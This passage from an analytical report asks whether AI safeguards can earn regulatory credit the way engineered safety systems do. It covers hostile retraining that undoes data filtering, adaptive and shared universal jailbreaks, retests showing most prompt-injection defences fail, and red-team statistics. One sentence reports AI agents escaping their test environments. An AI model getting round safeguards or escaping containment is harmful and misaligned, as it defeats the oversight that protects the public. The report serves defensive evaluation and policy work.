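The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the missing topics. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid the other defences. A firm that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore unlikely to undo the filter by accident, though it might undo refusal training that way.

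The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rent of three dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can easily run thousands more, but they expect suitable text to be harder to get. The research dataset they used, along with its test questions, cost its creators more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a dataset of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That could be an obstacle to a lone amateur, but it is less of one to a well-funded group, which can hand out copies once it has retrained the model.

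Other experiments suggest that the protection can be much easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents, a harmless substitute for dangerous ones, from the training text of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They then measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on before it could predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The smallest had needed 130,000, so filtering did not become harder to undo as the models grew. They then added suppression, training the model at regular intervals during pretraining to do worse on some of the removed documents. With suppression, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as much, but still only 0.01 percent of the text used in pretraining.

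The gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million is too large for the two studies to be measuring the same thing. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it can answer expert questions. A model may well pick up a field's style and vocabulary long before it knows much about the field. The models also differ in size, and medicine is a far broader subject than the one O'Brien and colleagues removed. Nobody can yet give a general figure for how much training it takes to undo data filtering, the way the Basel tables give a haircut for gold.

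How the developer filters training data also matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was only about 1/30. Hostile retraining also took 13 times as many tokens to undo the finer filtering as to undo a leading method of erasing knowledge after pretraining.

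Removing only part of a model's biology training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way, to stop refusing. The two then did about equally well on biology. Halving the chlorine in a tank halves the most it can release, but halving the biology text seems to have taught the model nearly as much biology, probably because the same facts appear in many documents.

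The comparison with chemical stocks fails in other ways. An inspector can measure the level in a tank, but a developer can only estimate what a model has learned from text that slipped past the filter. Refilling a tank also takes a physical delivery, ordered by an owner who answers to the regulator, whereas a stranger can train the filtered knowledge back into an open-weight model. Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can separate attacking computer systems from defending them, since both draw on the same skills.

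Even a successful filter leaves a model able to use dangerous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly on their own but well when the prompt included the summary that contained the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's handling of such topics, prevented this, but no combination the researchers tried withstood hostile retraining and a supplied text together. They suggest that this help is limited, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. That is a fair reply for a single fact in a short summary, but it is less convincing if the model can search through hundreds of technical papers and explain them to someone who could not follow them alone. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a field are worse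 at this kind of research than those that have it.

Filtering still has a better claim to credit than refusal training, because it changes what the model can do and the effect stays with the weights when they are copied. A regulator would have to test that effect after hostile retraining and with the relevant documents supplied to the model, since an attacker could create both conditions.

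## Adaptation: when the threat studies the defence

Most people who want to misuse a hosted model cannot remove its safeguards, but they can still look for a way past them. A safeguard does little good if they can keep trying until something gets through.

### Random demand and chosen demand

In safety engineering, a demand is an event that requires a safety measure to work, such as a broken pipe for an emergency pump or a flood for a river dike. Both demands are random, because neither event is chosen to exploit weak points in the pump or the dike. If the pump fails on one start in a thousand, an analyst can use that rate as the chance that it will fail in the next accident.

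People often choose the demands they place on an AI safeguard. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in 10,000. If everyone who sent such a request tried only once, one in 10,000 would get an answer. A determined attacker sends another request after each refusal, so the failure rate only indicates how many requests the attacker has to try. With n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

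| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A program sending one request a second would send 10,000 in under three hours. The pump would also eventually fail if someone started it thousands of times. But a plant needs the pump only in an accident, and nobody can keep repeating accidents until it fails.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who keeps repeating a request that the classifier always catches will never succeed, but one who learns from each refusal will probably need far fewer than 10,000 attempts. And because software failures are systematic, a request that gets through once will tend to get through again.

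### Bans and identity checks

The calculation so far assumes that a failed try costs the attacker nothing. The developer of a hosted model can change that by watching for suspicious requests and closing the accounts that send them. Suppose each failed try carries a 1 percent chance of a ban. If p is the chance that a try succeeds and b is the chance that a failed try leads to a ban, the chance that an account succeeds before the developer closes it is:

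p / (p + b × (1 − p))

With p at 0.0001 and b at 0.01, this comes to about 1 percent, and the average account lasts 99 tries. An attacker with 100 accounts gets about 9,900 tries in all and, as before, has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding. The attacker still needs the same number of tries, but with the ban uses up an account every hundred or so.

How much this protects the public depends on how hard it is to open an account. A program can open 100 accounts in an afternoon if the developer asks only for an email address, but if the developer asks for a passport and a payment card, the attacker has to steal or buy 100 identities. An attacker who can get only one has a 1 percent chance of success. Monitoring and identity checks therefore restore much of the protection lost to adaptation, even if the classifier is no better.

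When p is much smaller than b, the formula is approximately p/b. Making a ban ten times more likely then helps about as much as making the classifier miss a tenth as many requests, and may be easier.

Bans also affect honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million honest users who each send 1,000 requests a year, and the classifier wrongly blocks one request in 1,000. At a 1 percent chance of a ban for each blocked request, the developer would close 100,000 innocent accounts a year. It could have staff review each case first, which costs money, or ban less readily, which lowers b. Bengio and colleagues add that enforcement can hinder useful safety research and that some forms of misuse are hard to detect. If monitoring does not recognise a try as hostile, b is zero for that try, so the attacker can search without risking a ban.

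It is also zero for an open-weight model, since nobody can close the account of a person who runs the model at home.

### When one success serves everyone

A jailbreak can be passed on in a text message, whereas a pump's failure to start at one plant does not cause pumps elsewhere to fail. The most useful kind to pass on is a universal jailbreak, which works consistently across many harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that people have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including one that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship.

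Suppose 1,000 people each have one account and a 1 percent chance of success. If they work alone, about ten of them will succeed. If they share what they find, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and all 1,000 can then use the same method. When attackers share, the average attacker's chance of success matters much less than the best attacker's.

Someone who finds a jailbreak may also sell it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without well-paid, legitimate ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious finder may have reason to sell on a black market instead. A universal jailbreak can work on several developers' models. An attacker who finds one on a poorly monitored service may be able to use it on a well-monitored one, whose developer would have had no chance to ban them during the search.

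Sharing jailbreaks also makes past failure rates a poor guide to future ones. A classifier that missed one dangerous request in 10,000 last month may miss nearly all of those that use a jailbreak published this morning, even if its design hasn't changed.

A shared jailbreak does less lasting damage than a shared copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because the developer of a hosted model can block the jailbreak.

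### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about adaptive opponents well before chatbots existed. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a computer model that ranked the risk from deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The model used an event tree, a method from nuclear safety that breaks an accident into branching steps and gives each branch a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome. In the bioterrorism version, some branches were the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and experts estimated how likely each one was. A 2006 briefing that DHS later released describes the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".

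The National Research Council, which DHS had asked for a scientific review, disagreed. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), argues that representing terrorists' decisions only as random variables, as one would with natural disasters, is a fundamental problem. For decisions this complex, it says, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should first set out what the terrorists want and what they can see of the defences, and then work out what they would do. The Council also objected to how the model handled repeated attacks, because it thought a first attack would change every assumption behind the estimates. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until it had fixed these and other faults.

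*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses small invented cases to show how fixed probabilities go wrong. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are unlikely to work. The attacker therefore picks the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker knows it, however good the experts were.

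In another case the attacker can do research. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of working and attack B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which would cut the toll of either to 200,000. An analyst with fixed probabilities predicts that the attacker will choose B and advises spending everything on B. If the attacker knows no more than the analyst, that is the best choice, because it saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for splitting the budget.

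But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't, splitting the budget now saves 576,000 lives on average, while spending everything on defending against B still saves 540,000. The defender's estimates of the two attacks have not changed, but they leave out what the attacker can learn, and the better choice depends on that. Someone attacking a chatbot can do this kind of research with very little effort, because each refusal shows them that an attempt has failed.

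Past records can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has records of two types of attack and can strengthen the defences against only one. The defender does not know that some of the attackers were skilled and others were not.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
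| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens the defences against A. But B works about twice as often for each group, so a defence that pushes attackers from A to B would roughly double their success rate. An AI developer's logs could mislead in the same way if bored amateurs made most of the recorded attempts at one kind of jailbreak. That kind would look harmless until better attackers took it up.

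Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt make a serious case for the older method in a 2008 note that DHS commissioned. They accept that terrorists adapt, and propose estimating the probabilities for today's defences and estimating them again whenever the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between terrorism and natural hazards, because the probabilities for both depend on what the analyst knows at the time. They add that experts can often rank two threats even when they cannot put a number on either. For example, many would judge a radiological attack more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out.

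They also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using these methods alone, but wanted to supplement them, not replace them. The poll asked about the methods in general, and the specialists did not necessarily know the 2006 model, so it does not answer the Council's criticisms of that model.

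The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Ezell wrote that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge that only the attacker has, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

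Brown and Cox are right that using fixed probabilities can lead a defender to choose the wrong defence. Their cases show that this happens, but not how often. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's advice to re-estimate the probabilities after each change is sensible if changes are rare. It is harder to follow for AI models, where the developer may alter a filter and attackers may find a new jailbreak in the same week.

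The two sides also disagreed less than their tone suggests. The Council objected to relying exclusively on experts' probabilities, and it recommended models of the attacker's decisions in addition to event trees. A regulator of AI safeguards can have skilled people attack the actual safeguard and observe what they choose to do, much as American regulators stage mock attacks on nuclear plants. Terrorism analysts mostly lack this option.

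### Published defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions retested 12 defences that other teams had published, using attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email. The original papers had mostly reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had tested only against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

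"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences for language models, using attacks tailored to each defence and plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2 percent of attacks on a standard test let through 96 percent of these. Both defences against jailbreaks failed at least 98 percent of the time. Of the four filters that run separately from the model, three let through more than 90 percent of the attacks and the best let through 71 percent.

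Keeping a defence secret may not help much either. One of the 12 defences relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. An automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of the check and 95 percent with full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On the cases where they compared the contestants with their automated attack, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one contestant beat the defence in every case. Many contestants surely failed, but if attackers share what they find, the combined result is the relevant one.

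Image recognition researchers had the same experience over the previous decade, when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training meant to make open-weight models resist tampering has also held up much worse against other teams' attacks than in its developers' own tests.

These results do not show that a well-run hosted service would fail 90 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ample resources could beat each defence, and deliberately did not measure how much effort it took. No developer was closing the attackers' accounts. In their automated attacks on the filters, they could also see each filter's confidence in its verdict, which an ordinary customer usually cannot. Most of the filters were small models, and the study mostly tested each defence by itself. The results do give a regulator good reason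 to reject any claim for credit that rests on a fixed list of old attacks, because such a list treats demands chosen by an adversary as if they were roughly random.

Figures for leading models show a similar pattern, though less starkly. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but "remains relatively high". They base this partly on developers' own figures for the share of prompt injections that succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Newer models may well do better, but ten attempts is a small number. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 10 percent of the time within ten attempts would succeed 65 percent of the time within a hundred.

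### How quickly defenders can respond

Supporters of credit can fairly object that this account makes the defender look passive. The developer of a hosted model can also study attacks, and can update its safeguards for every user within days. An owner who finds that a dike is too low needs a construction crew to raise it, and that work does nothing for the other tanks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work on testing AI models, say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They dispute Google's claim that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

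Speed matters because the safeguard is weak for as long as a hole stays open. If someone publishes a new universal jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer takes five days to learn of it and block it, the safeguard is open a sixth of the time. A person who sends a dangerous request on a random day has a one in six chance of finding it open, but an attacker who waits for the next jailbreak gets through within the month. Brown and Cox make the same point about terrorists, whose chance of success depends on how long they are willing to wait for good conditions.

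The comparison with a reactor's repair deadline fails when the threat adapts. If a large pipe breaks on average once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance that it breaks during a given three-day pump repair is less than one in a million, so the plant can safely keep running in the meantime. But an unpatched flaw in an AI safeguard attracts people who want to exploit it, so three days would be a long time to leave it open if the jailbreak were already on social media.

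The developer also has to hear about the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak, and that for chemical and biological dangers a researcher must first be admitted to a programme and sign a broad confidentiality agreement. Such agreements may prevent the researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic set up a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of one model after the US government suspended access to that model in June 2026. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

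This account comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have a professional stake in better reporting, and developers may fix some jailbreaks they find themselves. But outsiders cannot check this, because no shared public figures show how long fixes take. The two want an independent body to collect reports, notify every affected developer at once, and publish the time to fix for each model. A regulator could require these figures before giving any credit for quick updates. Only hosted models could earn that credit.

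Safeguards can also deter attackers, whereas no physical barrier can deter a flood. Brown and Cox note that deterrence has no place in the analysis of engineered systems but matters a great deal in security. An attacker who expects a ban or a call from the police may give up, or may move to a model with weaker safeguards. In that case, the first developer would see fewer attacks and could claim that its safeguards worked, while the danger to the public stayed about the same.

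### Unskilled misusers

Most people who ask a model for something dangerous probably have little skill or patience, and even an imperfect safeguard stops nearly all of them. Nasr and colleagues accept this about filters, which they call limited but useful for blocking some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 people who ask for dangerous help, 990 try once and ten try 10,000 times each. With the classifier that misses one request in 10,000, and no bans, about six people get an answer. Without the classifier, all 1,000 would. If bans and identity checks hold each of the ten to a single account, the expected number falls to about 0.2. A rule that gave such a safeguard no credit would ignore a large reduction in misuse.

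The value of a safeguard that stops most attackers depends on the harm. If the model is helping people write fraudulent emails, the damage grows with the number of fraudsters, so stopping 994 out of 1,000 prevents most of it. If the danger is a biological weapon, one success may be enough, and the few who get through are the most persistent. They may lack the laboratory skill to use what they learn, but a group can combine people who are good at jailbreaks with people who are good at biology.

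The argument is weaker still because unskilled attackers can use methods that skilled ones share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks. A regulator that gave safeguards credit because most misusers are amateurs would need to check regularly that this was still true. The hazard itself may also be an attacker that adapts, since in 2026 developers reported that their own AI agents had left the test environments meant to contain them.

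## Failure rates: what would have to be known

To give an AI safeguard numerical credit, a regulator would need to know how often it fails. Engineers have such figures for pumps, and bank supervisors have them for collateral, because both can count many past cases.

### Counting pumps and prices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes failure rates for about fifty types of reactor equipment. Its *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007) draws mainly on a database to which every operating American plant reports. Between 1998 and 2002, operators tried to start motor-driven standby pumps 82,137 times, and 104 of those attempts failed, or about 1.3 per 1,000. After allowing for differences between plants, the NRC gives analysts an average of 1.5 failures per 1,000 starts.

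That count came from 887 pumps, with about 93 starts each. The NRC estimates that one plant in twenty has a failure rate at least 4.6 times the median.

Some equipment has too short a history for its failure rate to be estimated from records alone. The NRC found no failures in 468 demands on a type of valve opened by a small explosive charge. To avoid a failure rate of zero, it added half a failure to the count and one to the demands, which gives 0.5/469, or about one in 940. It had no data on diesel-driven pumps running for more than an hour, so it multiplied the rate for the first hour by 0.06. Figures like these depend more on judgement than on records, but they are explicit and another analyst can challenge them.

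Price histories serve the same purpose for haircuts. A supervisor can look up the price of gold for every trading day going back decades. Twenty years contain about 500 separate periods of ten business days, the time the Basel Committee assumes a bank needs to close out a deal. If the price did not fall by more than 20 percent in any of those periods, a 20 percent haircut looks safe.

All these figures assume that future cases will come from the same population as past ones. Next year's pumps, and the conditions in which operators start them, have to resemble those in the records. A haircut that a supervisor sets using data from calm years may be too small in a financial crisis.

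The NRC checks this assumption in several ways. Reactor equipment has become more reliable since the 1970s, so old records would overstate today's failure rates. The NRC chose five years of data as a compromise between having more failures to count and staying close to present performance. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), who updated the report under the same title, used only data from 2006 to 2020 for most equipment. The NRC also keeps separate estimates for some events that occur only in real emergencies, such as a pump having to stop and restart, because routine tests may not represent them.

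### The rule of three

Testers often see no failures, but they can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

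Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If the safeguard fails once, the same claim requires about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public sets of dangerous requests that researchers use to test AI models. The largest set has 2,100 requests. The last column below gives the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would show no failures on each set.

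| Clean trials | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Chance that a model failing 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically none |

The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative of the demands the safeguard will meet. For example, 30,000 rewordings of one request are not 30,000 independent trials.

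### Why software is harder

Testing becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is extremely small. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing would take for systems such as flight controls. Its example is a system that may fail in only one ten-hour mission in a billion, or about once every 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that a tester can rarely run more than ten.

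They also considered a possible shortcut, which is to predict how reliable a program will be after its next fix from how its failure rate fell after earlier ones. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control standard after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last fault.

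The time needed to verify a system depends as much on the rate of testing as on the standard. A flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second, and the tester can do little to speed it up. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the same standard would take 1.3 years to verify. They set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow.

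Software failures are also systematic, whereas a pump fails from random causes such as wear. As Butler and Finelli note, a program's faults are there from the beginning, and its failures look random only because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Language models complicate this a little because developers usually sample their output partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Still, the probability that it answers depends heavily on the request.

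Specialists disagree about how far these problems reach. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

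Modest reliability might be enough for an AI safeguard. In layer of protection analysis, a safeguard can receive credit even if it fails one time in ten, and 30 representative trials without a failure would support the claim that it fails no more often than that.

### Cheap trials and short-lived results

An AI developer can send 30,000 requests to a model in an afternoon, whereas nobody can burst 30,000 tanks to test their dikes. This comes close to the exception that Butler and Finelli set aside, because a safeguard may face only a few dangerous requests an hour while a tester can run thousands at once. Suppose that a developer expects 100,000 dangerous requests a year and would accept one safeguard failure in ten years. The failure rate would have to be at most one in a million. Showing this would take 3 million trials without a failure, which would cost $60,000 at two cents a trial.

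At this scale, another program has to judge whether each answer was harmful. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated graders against people's judgements of 600 answers. The graders missed 23.6 percent of the real failures and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers. If graders miss that many failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials no longer support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the tester would need about 39,000. If the false alarm rate held, those 39,000 trials would also produce around 900 false alarms for people to check.

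A grader can also distort the count by refusing to score some answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that the main grader in its experiments declined to score 240 of 8,003 answers. Of those, 197 came from one type of attack, and 152 of the 197 were successful breaches. A developer who counted every unscored answer as safe would therefore understate the failure rate.

The results also go out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues tested the latest models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. When they ran a second round two weeks later, three of the four companies had released newer models. An expert attacker had found ten broadly effective jailbreaks for biological weapons on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and found none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as before in each of the other four areas tested. The NRC can pool five years of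 records because a pump in 2002 is much like a pump in 1998, but a developer that did the same would be averaging over models that are no longer used.

To certify a system, engineers in aviation and nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. This argument usually holds until the design changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a firm using AI often builds on a model from another company, which may update it without notice. The firm then cannot keep the system it assessed from changing.

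A developer could repeat the trials after every update, and since they cost little, it seems reasonable for a regulator to require this. But running more trials does not make them more representative of real attacks, because every trial comes from the tester's idea of what an attacker might do, and attackers choose their own demands on the safeguard. The tester also has to know what the system is for. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model without defining the conditions in which it should operate, because it has too many possible uses. A narrower service, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one bank's accounts, would be easier to test.

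Records from real use could correct the tester's assumptions, as records of emergency starts do for pumps. But a safeguard failure is harder to notice than a pump that doesn't start, because the user gets a helpful answer and has no reason to complain. The developer may have a log of the conversation, but it won't be flagged if the classifier that does the flagging is the safeguard that failed.

A developer of a hosted model could look for these misses by having a person or a slower, better grader examine a random sample of the requests that its safeguards let through. If one in 100,000 of those requests was a successful misuse, a sample of 100,000 would contain one on average, and a sample of a million would give a usable estimate. This would measure failures on the real mix of requests, but it would reduce users' privacy somewhat. It would not show what anyone did with the answers, and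 nobody could do it for copies of an open-weight model running on private machines.

### What insurers did

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, so their behaviour is some evidence of whether such records exist. A fire insurer can offer a discount for sprinklers because it has records of many fires in buildings with and without them.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "absolute". Jones Day also expects many other insurers to adopt the ISO form. In July, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (2026)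 that insurers were moving very quickly to limit their exposure. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers exclude AI risks more often than they expressly cover them.

Verisk's standard generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance applies however well a business safeguards its model. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusion's definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code.

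This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The exclusions apply to ordinary businesses and to many kinds of harm, such as defamation by a chatbot. An insurer may also exclude a risk in order to sell cover for it separately. Fenwick compares the exclusions to the early treatment of cyberattacks, which insurers first excluded from general policies and then covered in policies of their own. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News sees the new forms as a step towards defining and pricing AI risk while claims are still developing. If insurers follow the cyber pattern, they may eventually collect the loss records that a regulator lacks. Nothing in the wording so far suggests that insurers can tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

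### The AI Security Leaderboard

Researchers lack failure records, so they have measured other things, and the most systematic public attempt is a leaderboard that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team chose another 500.

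*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested jailbreaks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI tried each jailbreak on a few goals first and continued with only the promising ones. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the goals in one area. In all, it ran several hundred thousand prompts.

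| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

None of these figures is the chance that a dangerous request gets through. The counts depend on who picks the attacks. For Grok 4.5, 6 percent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2 percent to 46 percent. A pump's failure rate does not vary nearly this much with the experience of the engineer who starts it.

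The zeros also leave room for effective jailbreaks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random combinations means, with about 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.3 percent of all combinations work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 could still work. A jailbreak that succeeded on 70 percent of the goals in an area would also count as a failure, although it would serve most attackers well. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which take more resources and can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol passed this test, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal jailbreak of the model for cyberattacks.

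The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but give little indication of how much useful help the attacker then gets, because Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The ranking is more dependable than the numbers. Results from random and expert attacks agreed closely on where the two weaker models were weakest, and the gap between the best and the worst is too large for grading errors to explain. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, not a certification of security. A regulator could likewise require a safeguard to pass it before considering the safeguard for credit, much as a borrower's own shares are ruled out as collateral before any haircut is set.

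### Expert hours, bounties and extrapolation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In late 2025 it reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models for some kinds of request, though the institute had broken every system it tested. Makers of safes have long used a similar measure, rating a safe by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to open it.

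The average number of hours experts need to break a safeguard resembles a pump's average time between failures, and a regulator could convert it into a probability with some assumptions. If experts take seven hours on average and are equally likely to succeed in any hour, an expert who gives up after one hour has a 13 percent chance of success. But the regulator would have to guess how many people of that skill will attack the model and how long they will persist. The figure also comes from a handful of experts, whose tools improve, and it applies only until one of them publishes the attack. Unlike a failure rate from random requests, it does indicate who can break the safeguard.

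Bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders to report flaws, bring in more people. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in a bounty programme for an early version of its classifiers, and about 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the upper limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. In February 2025 the company opened a later version to the public for a week. More than 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

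The two results are consistent, since one in 3,700 hours is below the limit. Such a limit implies little protection, because 25 people working full time supply 1,000 hours in a week. The chance of success per hour also depends on who is trying. Most of the participants may have had no realistic chance, while the person who succeeded might do so again in a day. For a standing bounty on a model already on sale, the developer usually doesn't know how many hours people have spent trying. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguard may be strong, or the prize may be too small to attract skilled people.

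A fourth approach tries to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic estimated, for each of a limited set of requests, the small chance that a model would give a particular harmful answer. They then measured how the largest of these chances grew as they added requests, and projected the trend to as many as a thousand times more requests than they had tested. Researchers can check this projection by running the larger number of requests, whereas they cannot check a prediction of when a program will run out of faults.

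Of the four measures, this comes closest to a probability of failure on demand. It is reliable only if later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, a weakness the NRC guards against with recent data and separate estimates for emergencies. That condition may hold fairly well for ordinary customers who stumble into dangerous subjects and for casual misusers who ask once and leave. A regulator could accept such a figure for those users if the developer measured it again after each update, and rely on expert hours to judge the safeguard against people who keep trying.

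## Independence between layers of protection

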